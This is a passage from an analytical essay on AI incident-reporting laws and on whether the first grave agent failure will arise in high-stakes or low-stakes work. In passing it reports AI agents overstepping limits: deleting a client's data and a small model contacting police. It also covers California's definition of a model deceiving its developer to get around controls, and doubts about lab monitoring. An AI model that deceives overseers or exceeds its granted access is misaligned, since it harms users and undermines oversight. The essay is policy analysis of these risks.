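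These laws do more to inform governments than the public. In California, the reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives the state some information about the work that outsiders see least.

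California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, or by someone tampering with or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, and Anthropic found no concealment in its four, so most probably wouldn't count.

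The laws also can't make a developer report what it hasn't noticed. A 72-hour deadline would not have revealed the January incident before Anthropic found it in August. The duty to report falls on the companies that develop models, so a bank or law firm whose agent destroys a client's data doesn't have to report it under either law. As a result, the laws should raise *r* mainly for very serious failures at a few large companies, and hardly at all for everyday work.

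### Where the first grave failure might happen

A grave failure, one that kills people or costs billions, is hard to overlook, so the chance of noticing a failure matters much less here than how many failures are grave. Suppose that five of the 10 high-stakes failures in the invented example were grave, but only one of the 1,000 low-stakes failures was. The first grave failure would then have a five-in-six chance (83%) of coming from high-stakes work.

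High margins strengthen this case because they can pay for the most capable models and for long runs, and they give a firm a reason to let an agent act before a competitor does. AI research combines these incentives with access to sensitive systems. If limited capability is the main protection, as Jurkovic and colleagues think, that protection will disappear first where firms use the newest models. This version of the prediction requires only that the most lucrative work give capable agents the most power, whether or not they cost more than people.

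The opposing case rests on people being able to stop a failure before it does harm. If they stop nine tenths of the high-stakes failures but only one tenth of the low-stakes ones, the expected number of grave failures falls to 0.5 in high-stakes work and 0.9 in low-stakes work. The chance that the first grave failure comes from high-stakes work drops from 83% to 36%.

An agent's access may also matter more than the value of its work. A cheap agent that sorts email needs access to email, and one that tidies up a company's files can delete them. If such access made one in 100 low-stakes failures grave, instead of one in 1,000, low-stakes work would produce 18 grave failures for every one in high-stakes work. The first grave failure would have only about a 5% chance of coming from high-stakes work. The Philadelphia tip did no harm, but it came from a nearly worthless task that happened to give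 a small model a way to contact the police.

Each case is stronger in some industries than in others. Brokers have automatic limits and courts have opposing lawyers, so agents doing high-margin work there still face checks. The first grave failure in high-margin work is more likely to happen at an AI laboratory, because the laboratories' agents can reach important systems and METR has doubts about the monitoring at one of the leading companies.
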